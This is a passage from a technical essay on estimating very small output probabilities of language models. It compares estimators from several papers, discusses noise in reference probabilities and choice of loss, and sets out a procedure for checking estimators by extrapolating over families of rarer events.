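| 10p | 40.5 | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| 100p | 4,900 | 16.2 | 3.62 |

The choice of α can decide the ranking of estimators that are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, though it would hardly matter if they were accurate to within 10%. The next table gives Parulekar and Liu's average losses. They add a small constant to u before raising it to the power −α, so that an estimate of zero receives a large but finite penalty.

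| Estimator | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Activation splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 7.9, 2,020, 857 |
| Gradient sampler | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Random-walk sampler | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

Under the symmetric loss, activation splitting does better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and practically ties with it on the two-layer model. Under the loss that penalises underestimates more heavily, QLD does better on all three. QLD tends to overestimate rare probabilities, which this loss penalises lightly. Activation splitting's estimates are closer to the reference overall but sometimes far too low. QLD's errors might therefore suit someone looking for a harmful output better than someone who spends their time investigating false alarms.

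The two importance samplers did best in Wu and Hilton's ranking but come last in Parulekar and Liu's. They often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Wu and Hilton's correction turns these zeros into a sensible constant, whereas Parulekar and Liu penalise them heavily. The QLD results also differ. Wu and Hilton noticed minor bugs in the search for QLD's direction but expected them not to affect the results. Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the same search and report that QLD improved.

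### Estimates that agree with each other but not with p

Parulekar and Liu also ran QLD and activation splitting five times on each of 264 targets. The typical standard deviation between runs was at most 0.04 powers of ten (about 10%) for QLD and at most 0.10 (about 25%) for activation splitting. But the errors varied much more between tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.8 powers of ten for QLD and 0.7 to 3.1 for activation splitting. Variation between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance of the error.

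A user who ran QLD five times would get estimates that agree to within about 10%, even when all of them are wrong by a factor of 50. Comparing the estimates with reference probabilities reveals this bias.

Wu and Hilton found that QLD improved with a much larger sample budget, but its loss levelled off above those of the importance samplers. They take this as evidence that a and b are not independent.

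### Noise in the reference probabilities

The reference probabilities are estimates too. At p = 10⁻⁹, 2³² runs give about four expected hits, so the reference probability has a relative standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu calculate that the error falls to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 4.8% at 10⁻⁷.

Half the square of these errors gives a rough noise floor for the Itakura–Saito loss of 0.12 at 10⁻⁹, 0.012 at 10⁻⁸ and 0.001 at 10⁻⁷. An estimator that always returned the exact p would still score about this much. The floor is small compared with the losses of 1.4 to 2.6 in Wu and Hilton's table, so noise doesn't explain why the estimators did badly. It would matter for a better estimator. A relative error of 10% corresponds to a loss of only 0.005, which is below the floor at 10⁻⁸, so the benchmark couldn't be used to confirm that accuracy on individual tokens near that probability. Measuring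 p to within a relative error of 10% takes about 100 hits, which 2³² runs provide only for p above 2.3 × 10⁻⁸.

Selecting tokens by their reference probabilities adds a bias near the lower cutoff. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ has about a 7% chance of producing five or more hits. If it does, it enters the benchmark with a reference probability at least 2.3 times too high, and an accurate estimate counts as an underestimate.

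To check how much the noise affects their comparison, Parulekar and Liu repeated it without the tokens with fewer than 20 or 50 hits. Activation splitting then no longer consistently beat QLD under the symmetric loss, especially on the two-layer model. They also grouped the tokens by number of hits, and the table shows these results for the two-layer model, with the hit counts converted into probabilities.

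| Reference probability | QLD | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 108 | 18 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 76 | 17 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 51 | 21 |
| 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 36 | 28 |
| above 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 89 |

The benchmark comes closest to testing for bounded relative error when it compares losses across token groups, because this shows whether the error grows as the event becomes rarer. QLD's loss rises sevenfold from the most common group to the rarest, while activation splitting's does not rise. Activation splitting therefore looks safer for rarer tokens, but its error is still far too large in the rarest group, where its loss of 18 is what a single estimate would score if it were wrong by a factor of about 120.

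The loss also explains part of the pattern. With the constant that Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero gives a loss of about 30 at p = 10⁻⁹ but about 3,400 at p = 10⁻⁵. The maximum penalty for an underestimate is therefore much lower on the rarest tokens. This favours activation splitting on those tokens, because its worst errors are underestimates, whereas the penalty for QLD's overestimates has no such limit.

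### How other recent papers judge their estimators

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make the same kind of comparison for randomly sampled replies. They use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed query. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model with a vector added to its activations to make harmful replies more common. They tested five models on 313 harmful queries, compared estimates from 1,000 replies with plain-sampling references from 10,000, and measured the average logarithm of the ratio between the two. They report that their method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies.

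For a probability of 10⁻⁴, a reference based on 10,000 replies will contain one hit on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. It can show whether an estimate has roughly the right order of magnitude, but little more. The reference's relative error is as low as 10% only when the probability is about 1% or higher.

Liu and colleagues use much larger reference runs for their rarest events. Their weighted ensemble method generates many replies in parallel with the original model. At set points, it groups the unfinished replies, copies some in groups that look more likely to lead to the event, and drops some from common groups. It then adjusts the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. In one test, the event was a small model continuing a children's story with toxic text. A reference run of 1,048,576 replies gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds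 to 13 hits and a relative standard error of about 28%.

Each run of the method generated 14,336 replies. One version's estimates averaged 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ over 40 runs. Liu and colleagues report its relative error as 1.0%, by which they mean the distance between the average estimate and the reference. The standard deviation of a single run was 2.07 × 10⁻⁵, so its relative error in the sense used here was 167%, compared with 237% for plain sampling with the same number of replies. The method therefore needs about half as many replies as plain sampling for the same accuracy. The average of 40 such runs has a standard error of about 26%, so its close agreement with the reference was partly luck.

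In their test on harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B, the events were much more common, with reference probabilities from 0.25% to 3.8%. With 1,024 replies per run and five runs per query, their method's average estimates differed from the references by 14% to 26%. When they ran Angell and colleagues' method, its estimates differed by 31% to 129%. With so few runs, these results are only weak evidence about which method is better.

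These papers differ in how much they prove. Wu and Hilton give no limit theorem for their estimators, and Parulekar and Liu's theorems are about their loss. Angell and colleagues note that their estimator is unbiased and converges to the true probability as the number of replies grows. Liu and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased however the algorithm groups the replies, and that it is approximately normal with variance σ²/N when the number N of parallel replies is large. They also derive a formula for σ², which shows how the grouping affects accuracy.

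The theorem of Liu and colleagues is asymptotic in N, with the event held fixed. For large N, the relative error is about σ/(p√N). Bounded relative error would require σ/p to stay below a constant as p falls, which the theorem doesn't establish. A limit in N is more relevant than a limit in p to someone with a single problem, because they can increase N but can't make the event rarer. However, the theorem doesn't specify how large N must be for the normal approximation to be accurate.

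### What an average score leaves open

The estimator with the lowest average loss over many tokens and input distributions may not be the best one for a particular problem. In Wu and Hilton's 24 combinations of model and input distribution, the random-walk sampler had the lowest loss in 12, the gradient sampler in 11 and QLD in one. On the four-layer model, the random-walk sampler had a loss of 0.55 on prompts that teach a pattern by example, against 2.30 for the gradient sampler. On Spanish inputs to the same model, its loss was 2.19, worse than both the gradient sampler (1.66) and QLD (1.77).

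A few extreme errors can also dominate an average. QLD's loss of 2,020 on the two-layer model at α = 2 comes almost entirely from hexadecimal inputs, where it was 14,600. On four of the other seven input distributions, it was below 5. Suppose that one estimator is exact on 95% of tokens and ten thousand times too low on the rest, and that another is ten times too high on every token. Their average Itakura–Saito losses are about 500 and 1.4, even though the first is within 10% of p on 95% of tokens and the second on none. Whether the first is preferable depends on how much harm the few severe underestimates would do, and a user with one token can't know in advance whether its probability will be one of those underestimated.

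The results also depend on the budget. Additional model calls improve QLD less than the importance samplers, so a larger budget favours the importance samplers, and a large enough one favours plain sampling. With 2³⁰ calls at p = 10⁻⁸, plain sampling would produce about 11 hits on average and have a relative error of 31%. Its Itakura–Saito loss would be below 0.1, far lower than any average in Wu and Hilton's table.

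An estimator that scores well on one event can do poorly on a closely related one. Liu and colleagues set up several estimators for toxic stories above one severity threshold, then reused the samples for lower thresholds. At the original threshold, the two importance-based methods were within 8% of the reference on average. At the lowest threshold, where the event was about seven times more common, they were about 60% too low because their proposals rarely produced the milder toxic stories. The weighted ensemble versions were within 15%.

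The score covers only models and probabilities for which someone can measure a reference. Wu and Hilton's largest model has four layers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply a form of splitting to models as large as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They draw random prompts from an artificial distribution and estimate how often they lead to extremely long replies, using as few as 200 model calls. For an event with probability 10⁻⁵, measuring a reference to within about 10% would take ten million calls. For a target token with probability 10⁻¹⁰, it would take a trillion, and even 2³² calls would probably produce no hits.

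## Judging an estimator where the true probability cannot be measured

At p = 10⁻¹², a reference run of 2³² model calls would produce 0.004 hits on average. Measuring p to within 10% would take about 10¹⁴ calls, so nobody can score an estimator there the way Wu and Hilton did. This is the strongest reason to want a result about trends, because only a trend connects the probabilities we can measure to the ones we can't. The theorems described earlier provide trends, but not for a trained transformer. The practical compromise is to measure how an estimator's error grows as the event becomes rarer, for as long as p can still be measured, and then extrapolate.

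### The procedure

1. Build a family of problems that contains the actual one. For M, D and t, this can be the family of thresholds γ on the margin, with the actual problem at γ = 0.
2. Measure reference probabilities by plain sampling for the members that are common enough. One large run covers every threshold, because an input's margin shows which of the events it belongs to.
3. Run the estimator many times on each of these members and measure its error.
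4. Fit a curve to the error as a function of −log p, leaving out the rarest members.
5. Compare the curve's predictions with the errors measured on the members left out.
6. If they agree, fit the curve again to all the members and extend it to the actual problem.

In step 3, the average over all runs is compared with the reference. If they disagree, the estimator is probably missing some triggering inputs. The spread between runs then gives the relative second moment m. The comparison with the reference becomes less sensitive as the event gets rarer. At p = 10⁻⁸, the noise in a reference from 2³² calls could hide a missed region that contributes a tenth of p.

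Because p is unknown at the actual problem, the problem's position on a horizontal axis of p is unknown too. A user can take p from the estimator's own result, or plot the error against γ instead, which is known to be zero at the actual problem.

### A worked example

Suppose an estimator has relative second moments m of 3, 4, 6 and 8 at p = 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸. The base-10 logarithm of m rises from 0.48 to 0.90, or about 0.14 for each tenfold decrease in p. If that rate continues to p = 10⁻¹², m grows by another factor of about 3.7, to about 30. The estimator would then need about 2,900 draws for a relative error of 10%, compared with 10¹⁴ for plain sampling.

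For the held-out test, we fit the line to the first three values only. It predicts 8.3 at p = 10⁻⁸, close to the measured 8. But this test extrapolates over only one factor of ten, while the forecast extrapolates over four factors of ten.

Measurement error also grows as the line is extended to smaller p. If the user runs the estimator 100 times at each p and the results are normally distributed, each value of m − 1 has a relative error of about 14%. The 95% range for m at p = 10⁻¹² is then roughly 18 to 54, assuming the relationship is a straight line.

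Four points are too few to establish that it is. The table compares it with a curve on which m, rather than its logarithm, grows linearly.

| p | Measured m | Straight line in log m | Straight line in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 6 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10⁻¹² | unknown | about 30 | about 15 |

The two curves fit about equally well but imply different limits. On the first, m grows like p^(−0.14), so the logarithmic ratio tends to 1.86 and the estimator isn't logarithmically efficient. On the second, m grows only like log(1/p), so the estimator is logarithmically efficient. The measurements therefore don't settle whether the estimator is logarithmically efficient, but both curves predict that a few thousand draws are enough at p = 10⁻¹².

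With 65,536 model calls, the user doesn't need a precise forecast of m either, because the relative error is at most 10% for any m up to about 656. m is 8 at p = 10⁻⁸, so log m could rise more than three times as fast as measured and m would still be below 656 at p = 10⁻¹².

For the Gaussian tail, where the answer is known, a straight line through log m for the shifted proposal at γ = 3 and γ = 5 predicts m ≈ 45 at γ = 10, where p is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. The true value is 12.7. The line overestimates m because m grows more slowly than any power of 1/p in this family, so a user who relied on it would take more draws than necessary.

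### A region that matters only at small p

Extrapolation fails in the dangerous direction when a new group of inputs accounts for most of the event's probability beyond the measured range. Suppose the event can happen in two regions. In region 1, the margins are spread out, so the probability falls steadily as the threshold rises. Region 2 consists of inputs whose margins are high enough to stay in the event at every threshold. Their total probability is 10⁻¹¹, but the proposal distribution produces them only once in 10¹⁰ draws.

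| Probability of region 1 | Probability of region 2 | Region 2's share of p |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0001% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ | 9% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹¹ | 91% |

At the first two thresholds, the estimates agree with the references, and the measured values of m are still 3 and 8 because practically no run includes a draw from region 2. The held-out test succeeds as before. In the last row, the user takes 2,900 draws and obtains an estimate of about 10⁻¹² with a reported relative error of 10%, but the true p is 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹. The estimate is 11 times too low, as in the earlier two-region example, but this time the user had first checked the estimator against measured probabilities.

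The reference run is unlikely to help. Among 2³² inputs from D, the chance of even one from region 2 is about 4%.

### Families that help to compute p

The sweep uses a family to judge an estimator. Many estimators also use their own family to compute p, such as the rising levels in splitting, and an error at any member can then affect the estimate.

Another such family comes from changing the model. Suppose a model that samples its replies at random almost never fails in some specified way, but a variant often does. Mixing their logits, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the variant, gives a series of models that ends at the original when α = 1. A user measures the failure rate at mixtures where failures are frequent enough to count, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate against α, and extends the line to α = 1.

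For a single choice between two tokens, one of which is a failure, the log-odds of failure equal the difference between the two logits, which changes linearly with α. When failures are rare, the log-probability is almost the same as the log-odds, so it should also be nearly linear in α. This approximation is poor above a failure rate of about one half, so the fit should exclude those mixtures. Long replies can fail in many ways, and the identity does not hold for them, so a straight line there is an empirical regularity that may not continue.

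For example, suppose two tokens, A and B, count as failures. The variant outputs A half the time, and the original does so with probability 10⁻⁸. Both output B with probability around 10⁻⁷. At mixtures where failures are common, nearly all of them are A, so extending the line to the original gives a forecast of 10⁻⁸. The original's failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, again 11 times the forecast. A direct check of the forecast is possible only when failures are fairly common. In 100,000 replies, the original produces 100 failures on average if their probability is 10⁻³, and one if it is 10⁻⁵.

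*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) changes the distribution of replies instead. It studies TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. The model generated completions of up to 100 tokens from one fixed prompt, and the paper measures each completion's log-probability and a readability index that estimates the age needed to understand the text. The rare events are extreme values of these properties, such as a children's story that is very hard to read.

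Their family of distributions weights each completion x by its original probability times exp(−λφ(x)), where φ is the measured property and λ is a bias. Setting λ = 0 gives the original distribution, and larger biases in either direction favour completions with more extreme values of φ. A random walk samples from each member of the family. Each step cuts the current completion at a random point, generates a new ending with the model, and accepts or rejects the result according to the change in φ. A standard method from computational chemistry then combines the samples from all the biases and reweights them to the original distribution. This method works only if neighbouring biases produce overlapping values of φ. Wu and Hilton's random-walk sampler, described earlier, draws from one member of a similar family, with the target logit as the property.

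In slides for a July 2026 talk, Dorman and colleagues report probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about 10⁶ samples, which they call a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. This is 10¹⁴, the number of direct samples that would contain one hit on average, divided by 10⁶. According to the paper, the readability estimate used about 7 × 10⁶ completions, which would lower the ratio to about 1.4 × 10⁷. Both ratios describe how far into the tail the method reaches, not how accurate it is there.

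The paper compares the method with 4.2 million direct samples, which took about the same number of tokens to generate. In the tails, the method's confidence intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from direct sampling. But 4.2 million samples contain at least 100 hits on average only for events with probabilities above about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵. No independent reference covers the more than nine orders of magnitude between that probability and 10⁻¹⁴.

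### Events with an easier reference

The structure of some events makes it possible to obtain reference values for probabilities far too small to measure by plain sampling. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) use this in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* to test an importance-sampling method for randomly sampled replies. The method trains a modified copy of the model to produce the event more often without departing too far from the original, then uses the copy as the proposal distribution.

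Most of their 319 events are of the form "this token appears somewhere in the reply". To measure such a probability, they generate ordinary replies and record the probability that the model gives the token at each position until it first appears. The expected value recorded at each position is the probability that the token first appears there, so the expected sum over positions is the probability of the event. Every reply contributes a positive amount, even if the token never appears. For the rarest events in their main tests, with probabilities near 10⁻⁹, the reference values have relative standard errors of about 1%. This method doesn't help with M because M either outputs t on a given input or doesn't, so each input contributes only 0 or 1.

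Yang and colleagues measure error as the number of powers of ten within which 95% of repeated estimates fall. On 60 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷ under GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, the error averaged 1.17, a factor of about 15, with only 128 replies per estimate after training. The error stayed roughly stable as the events became rarer. This is encouraging evidence about a trend, but each band of probabilities contains different tokens, so the comparison doesn't follow a single family of events as it becomes rarer.

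They also report how many replies are needed for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten, for events that require three tokens, either in a given order or in any order. They test five events of each type, all with the same model and ten-token replies. We can use these results for a rough version of the held-out test. For the table, we fit a straight line to the logarithm of the required number of replies against −log p, first without the rarest event and then with it.

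| | Given order | Any order |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the rarest event | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Replies predicted for it from the other four | 710 | 960 |
| Replies reported | 1,152 | 4,096 |
| Forecast at p = 10⁻¹² without the rarest event | 28,000 | 15,000 |
| Forecast at p = 10⁻¹² with it | 70,000 | 750,000 |

Both predictions are too low, the second by a factor of more than four. Including one more event raises the second forecast fiftyfold. With the same model and method, forecasts from the two types of event also differ by a factor of ten. Each event uses a different set of tokens, so some of the scatter may come from the choice of tokens rather than from rarity. Even so, errors this large are reason enough not to extrapolate over six orders of magnitude.

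One of their event types does form a family with a single rarity parameter. A simple classifier scores each reply for profanity, and the event is a score above a cutoff, so raising the cutoff makes the event rarer. The reference probabilities for this event come from counting hits and can't reach as low. At a cutoff of 0.999, plain sampling needed 34,858 replies to estimate the probability within a factor of ten, while the trained proposal needed 64. The plain-sampling figure implies a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁵.

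### Warning signs

Some failures of extrapolation can be detected without a reference value. An estimate may still change as the budget grows, whatever its reported error. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps in their random walks, some of the tail estimates changed by nearly their own size. They conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude but may still change substantially. They also discarded all samples from biases at which parallel walks disagreed. With a strong bias towards unreadable text, walks often got stuck on completions that repeated one syllable dozens of times.

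A stable estimate can still be wrong. Parulekar and Liu traced some of activation splitting's worst underestimates to the tails of the fitted activation distribution rather than to walks that were too short, so longer walks would barely change those estimates. A margin sweep might also miss this problem, because the lower thresholds depend mostly on typical activations, which the fitted distribution may describe well, while the actual event depends on the distribution's tails.

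Growing disagreement between methods is another warning sign. In Parulekar and Liu's tests, the gap between QLD's overestimates and the importance samplers' zeros was widest for the rarest tokens, and a user would see it even without a reference probability. Yang and colleagues ran Dorman and colleagues' random-walk method on the same single-token events as their own method, with 1.38 times the compute. It was accurate for moderately rare events but recorded no hits for events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two samplers that follow the same gradients may miss the same inputs.

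The choice of error measure can also hide poor estimates. The relative mean squared error penalises underestimates so lightly that an estimator whose results are far too low can appear to improve relative to plain sampling as p falls. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the event with the worst estimates, which had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, showed the largest apparent improvement over plain sampling. Their error measure in powers of ten avoids this because it assigns an infinite error to an estimate of zero.

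The effective sample size, a common diagnostic computed from the spread of the weights, has the same weakness as the sample variance. Yang and colleagues, who use it to adjust their training, warn that it can stay high while the proposal undersamples whole groups of triggering replies.

Finally, the slope may depend on the family. If a sweep over margin thresholds and a sweep over token replacements both lead to the actual problem but predict very different errors there, at least one of the extrapolations is wrong. Dorman and colleagues' results vary with the prompt. In an additional test on four prompts, their method reached further into the tails than direct sampling in nearly every case, but for one prompt it fell short of direct sampling in one tail.

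### A finite sweep compared with a theorem

A theorem about a limit covers every sufficiently small p, including values at which an undiscovered region would contribute most of the probability, because its proof has to account for the whole event. A sweep cannot do this, because measurements of m at any number of p values are consistent with any value of m at the next p.

However, the theorem's assumptions have to hold, and the user needs to know how small p must be for the result to apply. Some estimators in the earlier examples had bounded relative error but were useless at p = 10⁻⁸. A sweep tests the actual network, input distribution and estimator, including any faults in the code, and gives a number of draws that the user can compare with a budget. It can also show that an estimator already fails at p = 10⁻⁶, which is enough to reject it for most purposes.

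When a theorem covers a simplified version of the problem, we can take a candidate shape for the curve from the theorem and estimate its constants from the measurements. For the Gaussian tail, theory predicts that m grows in proportion to γ, so scaling the measured 6.7 at γ = 5 gives 13.4 at γ = 10. This is much closer to the true value of 12.7 than the straight line's 45. For a transformer, the shape would be a guess, but we can test it on the held-out members.

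How far to extrapolate is a matter of judgement, but the held-out test can set a sensible limit. The margin family can start at thresholds where p is 10⁻² and still have usable references at 10⁻⁸. If a curve fitted between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵ correctly predicts the error at 10⁻⁸, three orders of magnitude further out, there is some basis for a forecast another three orders out, at 10⁻¹¹. A test that spans one order of magnitude gives much less support for a forecast over four. The user should also inspect the triggering inputs at each threshold. If a type of input grows from 0.1% of the hits at one threshold to 1% at the next, it may dominate the actual event, and the proposal has to cover it. This inspection can only find types of input that the reference run or the estimator has already produced.
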